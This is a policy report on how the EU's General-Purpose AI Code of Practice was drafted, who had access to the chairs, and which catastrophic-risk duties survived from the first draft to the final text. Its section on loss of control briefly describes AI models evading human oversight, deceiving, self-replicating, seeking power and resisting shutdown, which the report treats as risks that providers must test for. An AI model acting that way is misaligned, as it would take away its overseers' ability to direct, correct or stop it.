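# Who shapes AI safety codes: participation in drafting and which catastrophic-risk provisions survive

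## What is an AI safety code, and why are outsiders invited to help write it?

An AI safety code is a written set of rules for companies that develop the most capable AI models. It sets out, in more detail than a statute usually does, which dangers a developer should look for, how to test for them, what to do when a test goes badly and whom to inform. The drafters often include the companies that will have to follow the code, along with campaigners, academics and AI safety researchers. Because these groups want different things, the finished text cannot fully satisfy all of them.

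The drafting of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is unusually easy to study because three public drafts came out before the final text of 10 July 2025. Anyone can compare the versions to see which duties lasted.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks and fit into many products. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the market. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law behind the Code, reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University,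 estimates that GPT-4 exceeded this threshold. Catastrophic risk is the part of systemic risk that involves mass harm, for example from weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

### Code, law, standard and company policy

A code is not binding in itself, unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers and which only the legislature can change. Providers choose whether to sign the Code, and the European Commission says in its questions and answers that it creates no new obligations. It offers one way to meet the obligations already in the Act.

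Technical standards are a third kind of instrument. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes "harmonised standards" as operational rules that European standardisation bodies write to support product safety law. Those bodies work by consensus. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities start by assuming it complies. Signatories to a code can only cite it as evidence of compliance, and the regulator still judges each case. CSET wrote that the Code carries a presumption of conformity, but the Act grants that only to standards. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the Commission has promised that for signatories it will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

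Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the Code's drafts. They didn't need consensus, so they could include a clause that most participants disliked, which a standards committee could hardly do.

A company's own safety policy is the furthest from law. Several developers publish a safety framework, a document stating how they assess risks, which level they accept and what they do when a model exceeds it. The company alone writes it and can change it. CSET summarised reviews of company practice in July 2025 and reported that acceptable risk levels were almost never defined. In one of those reviews, fewer than half the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Signatories of the Code still write their own frameworks and choose the level of risk they accept. But the list of what a framework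 must contain comes from outside the company, and the company must set its risk level before it considers releasing a model.

### What the AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).
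- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 adds very little to this. CSET's complaint about the second duty is fair, because the words "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" don't tell a provider what to do in practice. The article doesn't specify which risks count, whether anyone outside the company checks the tests, or how bad a result must be before the company holds a model back.

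The EU AI Act's *Article 56* leaves those questions to a code. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, must encourage and facilitate the drafting and aim for a code that covers the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing those risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The code should also take account of the needs of all interested parties, "including affected persons". It was due by 2 May 2025, and the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August.

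Under the article, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, other industry, academics and independent experts may "support the process". The legislators put the companies in the first group and their critics in the second, though one can read too much into the choice of verb.

Under Article 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A company that refuses to sign therefore still has all four duties but loses the ready-made way to show that it meets them. The Code's wording also matters to non-signatories because, as CSET pointed out, it is a useful signal of how much rigour the regulator may expect from them.

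While the chairs were drafting the Code, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, were jointly responsible for judging whether it was adequate, and the Commission could also give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since moved the judgement to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and removed the option of general validity.

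### Why legislators hand over the detail

The Commission's original 2021 bill, which predates ChatGPT, did not include codes of practice for these models, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states' Council proposed them. They were added during closed negotiations between the three institutions, apparently because of a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested legal norms for such models and argued for binding self-regulation. Industry's consent was therefore a goal from the beginning. It was also a goal in the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited people to take part and planned a closing meeting where providers could say whether they expected to use the Code.

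Time was also short, because the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models applied twelve months later. Under Article 55, a code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission had not yet requested one when the Code came out.

Outsiders are also invited for their expertise. *Recital 116* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, gives two reasons for consulting them: codes should reflect the state of the art and a diverse set of perspectives. The companies that build the most capable models hold much of the knowledge about how those models behave. A regulator that wants to write a workable testing rule has to ask those companies or the outside researchers who have tried to test the same models.

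The science of AI safety is also immature, which I think is the best argument for a code over a statute.

Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, yet CSET reported that the companies' existing tests for dangerous capabilities appeared to lack validity. Legislators would have to vote again to change a test method written into a statute, whereas the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. The chairs raised the same difficulty when they presented their second draft, stressing the need to balance clear commitments against the flexibility to adapt (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024).

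These reasons are in tension. A regulator needs providers' knowledge if it lacks expertise and their goodwill if it wants them to sign, and both needs give providers leverage over the text that no other participant has.

### What each group brings and wants

Providers know how their models work and what a given test costs. Only they have to carry out the commitments, so they have reason to want few commitments with predictable wording, and to keep trade secrets out of public reports. The European AI Office called providers the Code's "main addressees" and offered them separate workshops with the chairs.

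Businesses that build on other companies' models see what goes wrong in actual products. They depend on the provider for documentation and want it to be thorough, but they don't want to take on the provider's duties. Rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, care mostly about copyright and training data. Their dispute was largely separate from the safety rules, although it took up time in the same drafting schedule.

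Civil society organisations speak for people who are affected by a model they did not choose, and many work on discrimination, privacy or other fundamental rights. To join, they had to be present in the EU and show that they represented an affected group. Academics and independent experts took part as individuals and only had to prove their expertise, with no need for an EU presence.

The call did not list safety researchers as a separate group. They could join as academics, as independent experts or through a civil society organisation. "AI safety experts" appear as a separate group only in the European Commission's announcement of the finished text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Safety researchers bring methods for finding dangerous capabilities, and they tend to want tests before release, outside checks on those tests and a point at which a developer must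 stop. A rights organisation and a safety researcher may both want a strict code but disagree about which risks deserve space in it.

Member state governments followed the work through the AI Board. They want to protect their citizens and give their own AI companies room to grow. The 2023 paper by France, Germany and Italy shows that governments do not always push for stricter rules.

### From the July 2024 call to the July 2025 text

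The European Commission (2024) planned to have the Code ready by April 2025. It took three months longer.

- **30 July 2024:** The AI Office opens its call for participants, with a deadline of 25 August, and starts a public consultation.
- **30 September 2024:** Nearly 1,000 people attend the online kick-off meeting.
- **23 October 2024:** Providers hold their first workshop with the chairs, a date recorded in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
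- **14 November 2024:** The first draft appears, at 36 pages. Participants have until 28 November to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).
- **19 December 2024:** The second draft appears, at 66 pages, after 354 written submissions on the first. Comments close on 15 January 2025.
- **11 March 2025:** The third draft appears, about three weeks late. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) sets 30 March as the last day for written comments.
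- **2 May 2025:** The legal deadline passes without a final text. The AI Office now promises one "by August", as the law firm Slaughter and May reported.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the final Code in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.
- **2 August 2025:** The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.

The longest interval was the four months between the third draft and the final text, during which the public saw no new version.

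### Kept, diluted or dropped

Suppose an early draft contains this clause: "The provider will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a nerve agent, and will send the results to the AI Office within ten days."

If the final text reads "Within ten days of testing a new model for nerve-agent assistance, which it will always do, the provider will report the results to the AI Office", the clause is *kept*, because the rewording leaves the duty unchanged. If it reads "The provider will endeavour to test its largest models for nerve-agent assistance and will report significant results", the clause is *diluted*, because the verb is weaker, fewer models are covered, and the provider decides which results are significant. If the sentence disappears, or only a line in the preamble about the value of chemical safety remains, the clause is *dropped*, because the provider no longer has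 a duty.

Real drafts are harder to compare because the chairs reorganised the Code with every version. The first draft was divided into measures and sub-measures, while the third had 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security. A duty can move between drafts, so a comparison has to track it by content rather than by number. A weaker clause also doesn't prove that somebody lobbied against it. The Code may not go beyond the Act, so a chair might cut a sentence because it had no basis in the law.

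Drafting can also strengthen a code. "Will consider" can become "will", and the last draft can include a duty that no early draft contained. Counting only losses would make any drafting process look like steady weakening, so strengthened and added provisions count here as well.

Late changes need particular care because fewer people have a chance to object to them. When the final Code came out, several members of the European Parliament protested, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They alleged that the Commission had allowed text on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that the final Code had weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

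## Who took part in drafting the EU code, and what access did each group have?

Roughly a thousand people took part in drafting the Code, most of them through surveys and large online meetings. The providers also met the chairs privately. Their access had been disputed since autumn 2024, and in July 2025 some members of the European Parliament complained that providers had seen the final text first.

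Counts of the participants differ, mainly because they measure different things. The figure of about a thousand comes from attendance at the kick-off meeting. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first round of drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts the organisations approved by the AI Office, of which there were nearly 400.

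### How a drafting round worked

People could first influence the Code through a public consultation, which opened alongside the call for participants, before any of the text was written. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the chairs Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), reports that the consultation had received 427 submissions by the time it closed in September.

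Participants then chose one or more of four working groups, which met only online. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the safety rules, with one group each for risk assessment, technical safeguards and the providers' internal governance.

The European Commission's published timetable for the second draft shows how a round ran. A survey opened when the draft came out in December, the working groups met in the week of 13 January, and written comments closed on 15 January. The following week, the chairs held workshops with the providers and met the AI Board's subgroup on general-purpose models. A summary plenary on 27 January ended the round. On that timetable, providers could still discuss the draft with the chairs after written comments had closed.

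The survey on the second draft drew 336 submissions, down slightly from 354 on the first. Participation seems to have fallen further on the third draft. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher who requested the Commission's files through the website AsktheEU, listed about 229 general feedback forms on the second draft and 158 on the third. Forms for the working group on risk assessment fell from about 150 to 107, also a drop of roughly 30 per cent. The shorter deadline may explain part of the fall, since participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft and nearly four weeks, including Christmas, on the second.

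Governments had separate access to the chairs. The AI Office briefed the AI Board in December 2024, and the Board's subgroup was scheduled to meet the chairs in January and March. The European Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting on 11 December. The AI Office also let public bodies from around the world that work on AI risk observe the plenary.

### The thirteen people who held the pen

The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. Oliver and colleagues list the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including "absence of financial interests") and a mix of genders and countries. The descriptions below come from the Commission's biographies of all thirteen, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced.

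| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (human-centric AI), Alexander Peukert (copyright law) | Rishi Bommasani (societal impact of AI models), Céline Castets-Renard (technology law) |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI for science and medicine, and its safety) | Marta Ziosi (standards for the most capable AI), Alexander Zacherl (built evaluation teams at the UK AI Safety Institute) |
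| 3. Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio (deep learning) | Daniel Privitera (lead writer of an international report on AI safety), Nitarshan Rajkumar (co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute) |
| 4. Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (technology policy, former member of the European Parliament) | Markus Anderljung (AI regulation), Anka Reuel (technical AI governance) |

Four or eight of them came from AI safety research, depending on how broadly the field is defined. Zacherl, Privitera and Rajkumar had all worked for a government safety institute or on the international safety report. Bengio is the fourth, having chaired that report, although the Commission's biography covers only deep learning. Including researchers on the safety and governance of advanced models adds Samwald, Ziosi, Anderljung and Reuel. All eight were among the nine people in charge of the safety rules, and the ninth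 was Schaake.

Safety researchers had no workshop of their own and no reserved seats, but most of the people who wrote the safety drafts came from their field. Rights organisations had no comparable presence in those three groups. The closest was Ziosi, who had studied algorithmic bias and founded a non-profit. The chairs served as individuals and had no duty to represent their fields, but people who have spent years working on dangerous capabilities probably find it easier to draft clauses about them than about discrimination.

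Three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers did not doubt the chairs' technical ability, but argued that a text with real legal weight needed a lawful procedure. He pointed out that a 2012 EU regulation governs how harmonised standards are made, whereas the drafting of the Code rested only on Article 56, which has almost no rules of procedure. He also objected that academics led the work, many of them without legal expertise or experience of technical standardisation, while standards experts had no meaningful part in it.

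The biographies partly support this criticism. Two of the thirteen were law professors, but both worked on copyright, and none of the nine biographies in the safety groups mentions legal training. Ziosi's research on standards is not the same as years on a standards committee. But Ebers acknowledged that the standards bodies' discussions of general-purpose models were still early and mostly informal, so there was little relevant experience to recruit. The claim that the Parliament had no input and the member states had no oversight is overstated, because the chairs met with both. Part of the legal argument also rested on the assumption that the Commission would adopt the Code through an implementing act, an option that legislators removed in 2026.

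Joanna Bryson, an academic who works on AI ethics, passed on a harsher version of the complaint. Her *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* reports a worry that "regulatory amateurs", many of them paid now or in the past by companies hostile to EU digital rules, were bypassing the EU's legitimate procedures. The chairs' biographies offer little support for the claim about pay. Zacherl had once worked at DeepMind, but the selection criteria ruled out current financial interests.

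Industry saw the same thirteen people differently. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register that names no author, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of rules that went far beyond the Act.

### Closed workshops for providers

The Commission said openly that providers, as the Code's main addressees, would get extra meetings. According to its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussions with guiding questions, some of which could come from the providers' consultation submissions. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

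The first workshop took place three weeks before the first draft came out, so providers could discuss all the main topics, including systemic risk, with the chairs while there was still no public wording to defend. Before that draft, everyone else could take part through the consultation and the kick-off plenary.

To compensate, the AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with all plenary participants. A campaigner would have learned from such minutes which measures the providers were resisting, but not which company was resisting them.

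### The April 2025 investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published a joint investigation at the end of April 2025. They interviewed insiders, some named and others anonymous, and analysed lobby papers. These included confidential papers that Microsoft and Google had submitted to member state governments, which objected, among other things, to the mandatory status of large-scale discrimination as a risk. The investigation gives a fairly detailed account of what taking part was like, but it can't show how widespread each complaint was, because both groups campaign against corporate influence and they didn't say how many people they interviewed.

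Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. They communicated with the chairs mainly through working group meetings and plenaries, where they had to submit questions beforehand on a platform called Slido. Other participants upvoted questions, and the AI Office normally took the top ten, though Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the office sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during meetings, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said they could react only with emojis.

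Up-voting favours questions that many people already share. A specialist with a precise objection to, say, the wording of a testing rule would need dozens of strangers to recognise its importance. Finding allies was also difficult. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards.

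The other complaint was a lack of time. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The delayed third draft arrived without notice. Many civil society organisations had one or two people to follow the entire process, and an anonymous source at a non-profit claimed that the large technology companies had more policy staff than all of those organisations combined.

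Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, but van der Geest said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. By then, providers had been meeting the chairs since October. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of the council's officers spoke to the investigators and repeats the criticism that the process favoured industry.

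Google had made the opposite complaint. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount. If fifteen companies were nearly half the list of providers, just over thirty of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. But the chairs decided on wording by weighing arguments, not by taking votes, so regular conversation with them gave a group more influence than numbers did.

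The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels", as Cynthia Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of provider-only workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, quoted by the investigators, offered a better defence. He said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society got a role that the Act did not require and providers got direct access.

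Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank, reports that some people praised the drafting process as inclusive but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers to entry. Opening the provider workshops to everyone would not have removed these barriers. A small rights organisation with no machine learning specialist would still have struggled with a 66-page draft over Christmas. Chatham House called the process transparent and inclusive, but wanted the AI Office to help produce a public report on how the drafting had worked, including which meetings should be open.

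Whether the providers' better access changed the text is a separate matter, which the investigators' interviews alone cannot settle.

### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired outside help to run the process, a decision covered in MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed stakeholders, handled communications and prepared meetings by collecting questions. They also reviewed or summarised written submissions for use in the drafting. Summarising is the sensitive task because each round drew several hundred submissions, and a summary can determine which points the chairs notice.

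All three contractors had ties to model providers. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and it won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while working on the Code. Intellera had belonged since April 2024 to Accenture, which sells services built on Amazon, Google and Microsoft technology. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in CEPS's research priorities.

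EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality, and the Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious than they were. He said that the Commission has wide discretion and that business ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but that the arrangement might still be a problem democratically. The investigators found no example of a contractor distorting a submission. Wavestone declined to specify its tasks, and the other two contractors did not respond.

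In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint targeted Wavestone and Intellera, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The groups had a precedent in a 2020 case, in which the Ombudsman warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said the Commission had not responded to them before they complained.

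There appears to be no published decision on the complaint. In spring 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho described three open inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the contractors (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). One was about possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on energy reporting. The inquiry that closed in October 2026 was also about energy, not about who had helped run the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

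### Who saw the late text

The complaints about access became more serious between the third draft and the final text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights, and Oueslati worked on EU AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.

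The opinion piece named neither the companies nor a source for the claim. The lawmakers' letter that IAPP quoted two weeks later made a similar allegation, qualified with "reportedly", but about "most providers" rather than a few US firms. Both accounts may come from the same rumour. If either is right, those providers could object to particular sentences while everyone else had only the third draft to work from.

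### Walking out or staying

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April 2025. It blamed the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Eunews reported that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, told reporters the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. The group gave up little by leaving then, because the last written comment period had ended three days earlier.

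Others had the same doubts but stayed. One anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying involved let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the bare minimum might fall even lower if groups like theirs left.

A provider could threaten to leave with much greater effect than a civil society group could. Meta announced in February 2025, when only two drafts existed, that it would not sign. A code without the main providers' signatures would have been close to worthless to the Commission, and a civil society representative told the investigators it would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". When a press freedom group walked out, the Commission lost some legitimacy but could still publish a code that companies would use.

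### What the public can check

The drafts, the chairs' names and the number of submissions in the main rounds are public. The Commission did not publish the submissions as a set, so Carvalho had to request them in December 2025, along with the participant lists, the workshop minutes and papers on the contractors' tasks.

On 10 February 2026, well past its legal deadline, the Commission listed the kinds of documents it held and proposed that Carvalho narrow the request to fifteen. Carvalho replied that fifteen was too few for research and returned a list with approximate numbers: five sets of workshop minutes, eight contract documents and progress reports, and some 1,400 consultation submissions and feedback forms. The Commission then sent three replies with seventeen attachments in total.

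The investigators' sources said that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. If the Commission holds five sets of workshop minutes, as the list suggests, then they were written but not passed on.

Some participants published their own views, such as Bryson, who posted a page-by-page response to the third draft on a blog. The German lobby register publishes papers from companies and associations whether or not they seek attention. The Microsoft and Google papers came out only because someone showed them to campaigners. Any comparison of what each group requested with what it got therefore relies on a lopsided sample, which overrepresents participants who wanted an audience and companies whose papers leaked.

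## Which risks stayed on the mandatory list?

Four of the six risks on the first draft's list were still mandatory in the final Code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and manipulation. The chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control. In March 2025 they removed large-scale discrimination from the list, and the final text only partly reversed that change.

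A company that signs the code must assess every risk on the list for each model with systemic risk, even if it thinks the risk is remote. For any other risk, the company decides whether it counts as systemic. Later steps, including outside testing, cover only the listed risks and those the company has judged systemic.

The table traces each risk from the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), through its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, to the final text. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, hosts the final text as the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

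| Risk | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory, under its old name | Mandatory |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" | Mandatory, as "harmful manipulation" |
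| Automated AI research and development | Mandatory | Example within loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on when looking for further risks |
| Privacy | Optional | Signatories must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |
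| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question to participants | Signatories must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Example to draw on |

The wording of the four risks that stayed also changed. The first draft covered offensive cyber capabilities in general, but from the second draft on, the entry was about large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The third draft added accidents to the weapons entry, and the final text also covers dangerous materials and their release and distribution.

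The definition of manipulation narrowed the most. In the first draft, it included mass disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The final entry covers the strategic distortion of what people do or believe, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model that fills the internet with careless errors would not count, because the errors aren't aimed at anyone. False content in general appears only among the examples of further risks, so the mandatory entry leaves out much of what worried Reporters Without Borders.

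### Loss of control and automated AI research

In the first draft, loss of control was a single line about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. The second draft renamed it and gave examples, such as a model that evades human oversight or tends to deceive. The chairs restored the old name in the third draft after participants said it was clearer. That draft counted a loss of control only if it might lead to large-scale safety or security threats or set off another systemic risk.

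The final text defines the risk more simply, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. This provision is stronger than the original. An evaluator can test whether a model resists shutdown when it has the chance, whereas a general "inability to control" is harder to test. The entry also no longer mentions large-scale threats.

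Automated AI research had its own entry in the first draft because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. The risk did not require loss of control, so a model that let a company do five years of research in one year would have qualified even if it obeyed every instruction.

The second draft moved automated AI research into loss of human oversight as an example but kept the point about speed. The third draft dropped that point and mentioned autonomous AI research that could lead to the unpredictable emergence of new high-risk models without adequate safeguards. The final text lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" among the possible causes of a loss of control. An appendix also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

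A provider must therefore still consider this ability when it identifies sources of risk, and it must tell the AI Office how it uses the model to develop other models. But the provision is diluted, because the provider doesn't have to decide how much research acceleration is acceptable while humans remain in charge.

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, objected to the original entry in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft. It argued that automating research was not in itself a risk and could at best contribute to other risks. In the second draft, the chairs similarly clarified that capabilities are not risks in themselves. This is correct, but the ability to find software vulnerabilities isn't a risk in itself either. For cyber offence, the chairs solved this by naming the harm, large-scale attacks. They could have done the same for research by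 naming the danger that models improve faster than companies and regulators can make them safe.

### How discrimination left the list

The first draft had one line on large-scale illegal discrimination, and the second explained what it meant. One example was a model widely used in high-stakes automated decisions, where it could discriminate illegally against large numbers of people. Another was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to the many products other companies build with it. The entry excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse. As with every identified risk in the second draft, providers had to define a level they would consider unacceptable.

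In leaked lobby papers reported by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The phrase is the heading from the second draft, so the papers were responding to that version. The investigators concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions on minute details of the Code. The wording could also have come from a shared trade association, but that would still be a form of coordination. The match shows that the companies made a joint request, but it does not show whether the chairs acted on it.

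As the companies had asked, the third draft, in March 2025, moved "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other risks for potential consideration. A provider had to select it for assessment only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said the providers would be the ones deciding what was foreseeable.

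Even a selected risk had a weaker status than before. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites a note in which the chairs said they had made risk tiers mandatory only for the four listed risks. Tiers are the levels of danger against which a company measures its model. Two of the three writers took part in drafting the code, and Caroli had helped write the Act as a Parliament staffer.

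The protests overstated the change. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with sixteen signatories published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, said the third draft had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures. Of these risks, only discrimination, a fundamental rights issue, had ever had its own place on the mandatory list. The first draft said signatories to the code "may" identify privacy as a further risk, and the chairs asked participants how the list should deal with abuse material. Under the second, signatories committed to considering all of these risks. Under the third, they would do so only "as appropriate". This weakened the commitment, but no draft had required a full assessment of privacy or abuse material.

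### What the final text restored

The final text has a stricter procedure for finding risks beyond the four it specifies. Every signatory must go through it, whether or not it already suspects a further risk:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It starts from the five types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk and draws on a set of examples. These include non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, democratic processes, public mental health and concentration of power.
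2. It analyses the nature of each risk and where it comes from.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

A risk that passes the third step is treated almost the same as the four specified ones. The provider must write scenarios for it, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. The main difference is that, to judge acceptability, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities for the four specified risks, but may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. That seems reasonable for discrimination, because unfair treatment doesn't increase in clear steps as a model becomes more capable.

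These requirements are considerably stronger than those in the third draft. A provider can no longer skip the search for risks on the grounds that it foresees none, and it needs an acceptance criterion for each risk it identifies. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. If the AI Office publishes relevant information about discrimination by such models, signatories must take it into account when they compile their lists.

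Discrimination can still drop out at the third step, because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company finds that its new model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. It has to put discrimination on its working list. But if its previous, much weaker model did the same, the company can argue that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it at this step. Under the second draft, the company would have had to say how much discrimination was unacceptable.

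Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so the AI Office can ask to see their reasoning. Still, the provision is diluted, because the final text restored the duty to look for discrimination but not the duty to assess it fully.

### Does the Act require rights risks on the list?

A systemic risk has to meet three conditions under Article 3(65) of the Act:

- It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
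- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

The chairs relied on the capability condition, explaining in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Within a week, CDT argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had turned the definition into a causal test, so that a rights risk would count only if it came from whatever makes a model more advanced than others. In CDT's view, scale matters too, because a bias does far more damage in a model that thousands of products use than in an obscure one.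 The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), another participant, also warned in its published comments that the draft was moving away from protecting fundamental rights.

Late in March, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They were the Parliament's lead negotiators and the representative of the Spanish Council presidency. They argued that the Act names fundamental rights and that legislators had never meant the assessment of risks to those rights to be voluntary. In the passage quoted in the joint letter, they described systemic risks as "inherently" significant and saw no need to narrow them further by severity.

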